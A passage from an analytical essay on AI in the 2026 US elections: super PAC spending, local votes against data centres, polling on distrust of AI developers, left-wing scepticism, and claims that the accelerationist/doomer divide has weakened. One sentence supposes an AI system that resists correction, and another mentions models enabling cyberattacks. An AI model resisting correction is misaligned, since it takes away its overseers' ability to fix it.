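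In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

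Democrats won control of Congress in a very bad year for Republicans, so the results are weak evidence of how much difference either network made. Public First gave itself too much credit when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". According to Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who also lost.

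White's larger totals also need careful reading. She found that in the competitive races called by the morning after the election, cryptocurrency and AI committees had together put $74.7 million into losing campaigns and $28.3 million into winning ones. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate, an effort unrelated to the dispute over AI safety.

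The spending shows that neither network treated AI as a contest between the parties. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative committee, did, spending $81,000 on an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost, though this was a very small test of the message.

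### Data centres and public opinion

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports a count by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two exceptions.

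Ohio held 21 of these 41 votes, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the votes were not a national sample. The exit polls covered a much broader group. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also did not want a data centre nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

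Other polls seem to contradict this. An NBC News poll in October found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI had come last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The results differ largely because pollsters asked different questions. A voter who can name only one issue will usually choose something like the cost of living, but may still call data centres a major factor when asked about them specifically. The two concerns also overlap, because the chief complaint about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. Buchanan's respondents still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

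Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans turning against data centres as well, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. That is plausible, but Democrats may also have used the issue more in districts that were already hard for them to win.

People can oppose a data centre without supporting AI safety. A resident worried about electricity bills might be satisfied if the developer built its own power station, but that would do nothing about an AI system that resists correction. Data centre opponents and AI safety advocates could still want the same thing for a while, since fewer data centres would slow AI development.

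*National AI Toplines* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, covers attitudes to AI companies and regulation more directly. It reports an online survey of 2,257 likely voters from 24 and 25 November 2025, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. Asked whether they trusted or distrusted AI developers to "adequately prioritize safety", 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans said they distrusted them. Only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said they trusted them.

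The survey also asked people what worried them more about regulating AI, and then about regulating business in general. Most Democrats (65%) and most Republicans (61%) gave opposite answers about business, but 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer about AI. Given how few of them trusted the companies, both groups presumably worried more that government would do too little. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, especially one taken a year before the election, but slanted wording less easily explains the contrast between the two questions. Many Republicans who distrust regulation in general seem to make an exception for AI.

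### Why many on the left distrust both camps

Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* largely agrees. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange words without understanding them.

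The linguist Emily Bender did the most to spread this view. She and three colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, published the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what words mean. *Transformer* objects that no improvement in the systems could count against this claim, so it is a philosophical position about meaning, not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Predicting words well across millions of cases may also require a system to build some internal model of the world the words describe.

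The events of 2026 favour Transformer on the practical question. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that AI's progress, already slowing, would stall, but it did not. By May, Frazier writes, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that attackers with little skill could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI to carry out extensive cyberattacks. An attack that locks a hospital's records does the same harm whether or not the model understood what it was doing. People who expect a bubble to burst also have little reason to prepare laws for AI that keeps improving.

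The left's distrust of the companies is better founded. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who does not think AI is just autocomplete, points out that the technology industry spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies with little productive use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, says newcomers who hear executives warn that their technology might destroy the world, and then watch them build it, conclude that the executives are either reckless or insincere.

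The investor Roger McNamee went further, telling Woolf that companies began talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their products look revolutionary. This may be true of some executives, but it cannot explain why researchers worried about AI in the 2000s, when there was almost nothing to sell.

The election spending gave people on the left another reason to reject both camps. An investment firm's founders and OpenAI's president funded much of one network, and Anthropic funded much of the other. White herself describes an industry divided over how it wants to be regulated. A voter who wants workers or the public to control AI could reasonably feel that neither network represented them. The Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists in favour of stronger regulation, offered a small-scale alternative.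 It spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the votes on data centres as a fight against "tech oligarchs", a description Bannon might also accept.

The charge of neglect fits left-wing magazines and academics better than politicians. Sanders has warned repeatedly about AI's dangers and in December 2025 called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Bores told Transformer that his constituents came to him worried about what AI could do, rather than convinced that it was fake.

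### Has the two-camp picture collapsed?

Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued in May 2026 that the division between accelerationists and doomers had collapsed within days. The Trump administration was firmly accelerationist at first. Vice President Vance dismissed safety concerns in a speech in Paris, and the White House withdrew Biden's AI policies. After the findings on cyberattacks emerged, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their most capable models from general release. The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of models before release, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

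Frazier thinks the choice was always false. A person can want AI to spread quickly and still oppose releasing powerful tools for cyberattack while hospitals and water systems cannot defend themselves. But he denies that the president can impose such a review alone, citing the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills. He wants Congress to pass a law, with expiry dates so that the rules do not stay in force after the evidence for them is out of date. Frazier has posts at the Cato and Abundance institutes, which generally favour free markets, so his support for mandatory vetting is some evidence that the old division has weakened.

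The dispute had not weakened everywhere. The fight over Bores came a month after Frazier's essay, and the two networks were still spending against each other's positions in November. Frazier's compromise also works best for cyberattacks, because testers can show what a model can break into. It does not settle whether developers should pause if they cannot tell what goals a more capable system has learned, and accelerationists and safety advocates still disagree sharply about that.

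The division into two camps still describes donors and activists fairly well, but it describes the parties poorly. Republicans helped defeat the moratorium, and a Republican administration that had dismissed safety concerns began to consider testing models before release. Voters in both parties opposed data centres for reasons neither camp had given them. With Democrats taking over Congress and Trump still in the White House, a law to vet new models or override the states will ordinarily need support from both parties.
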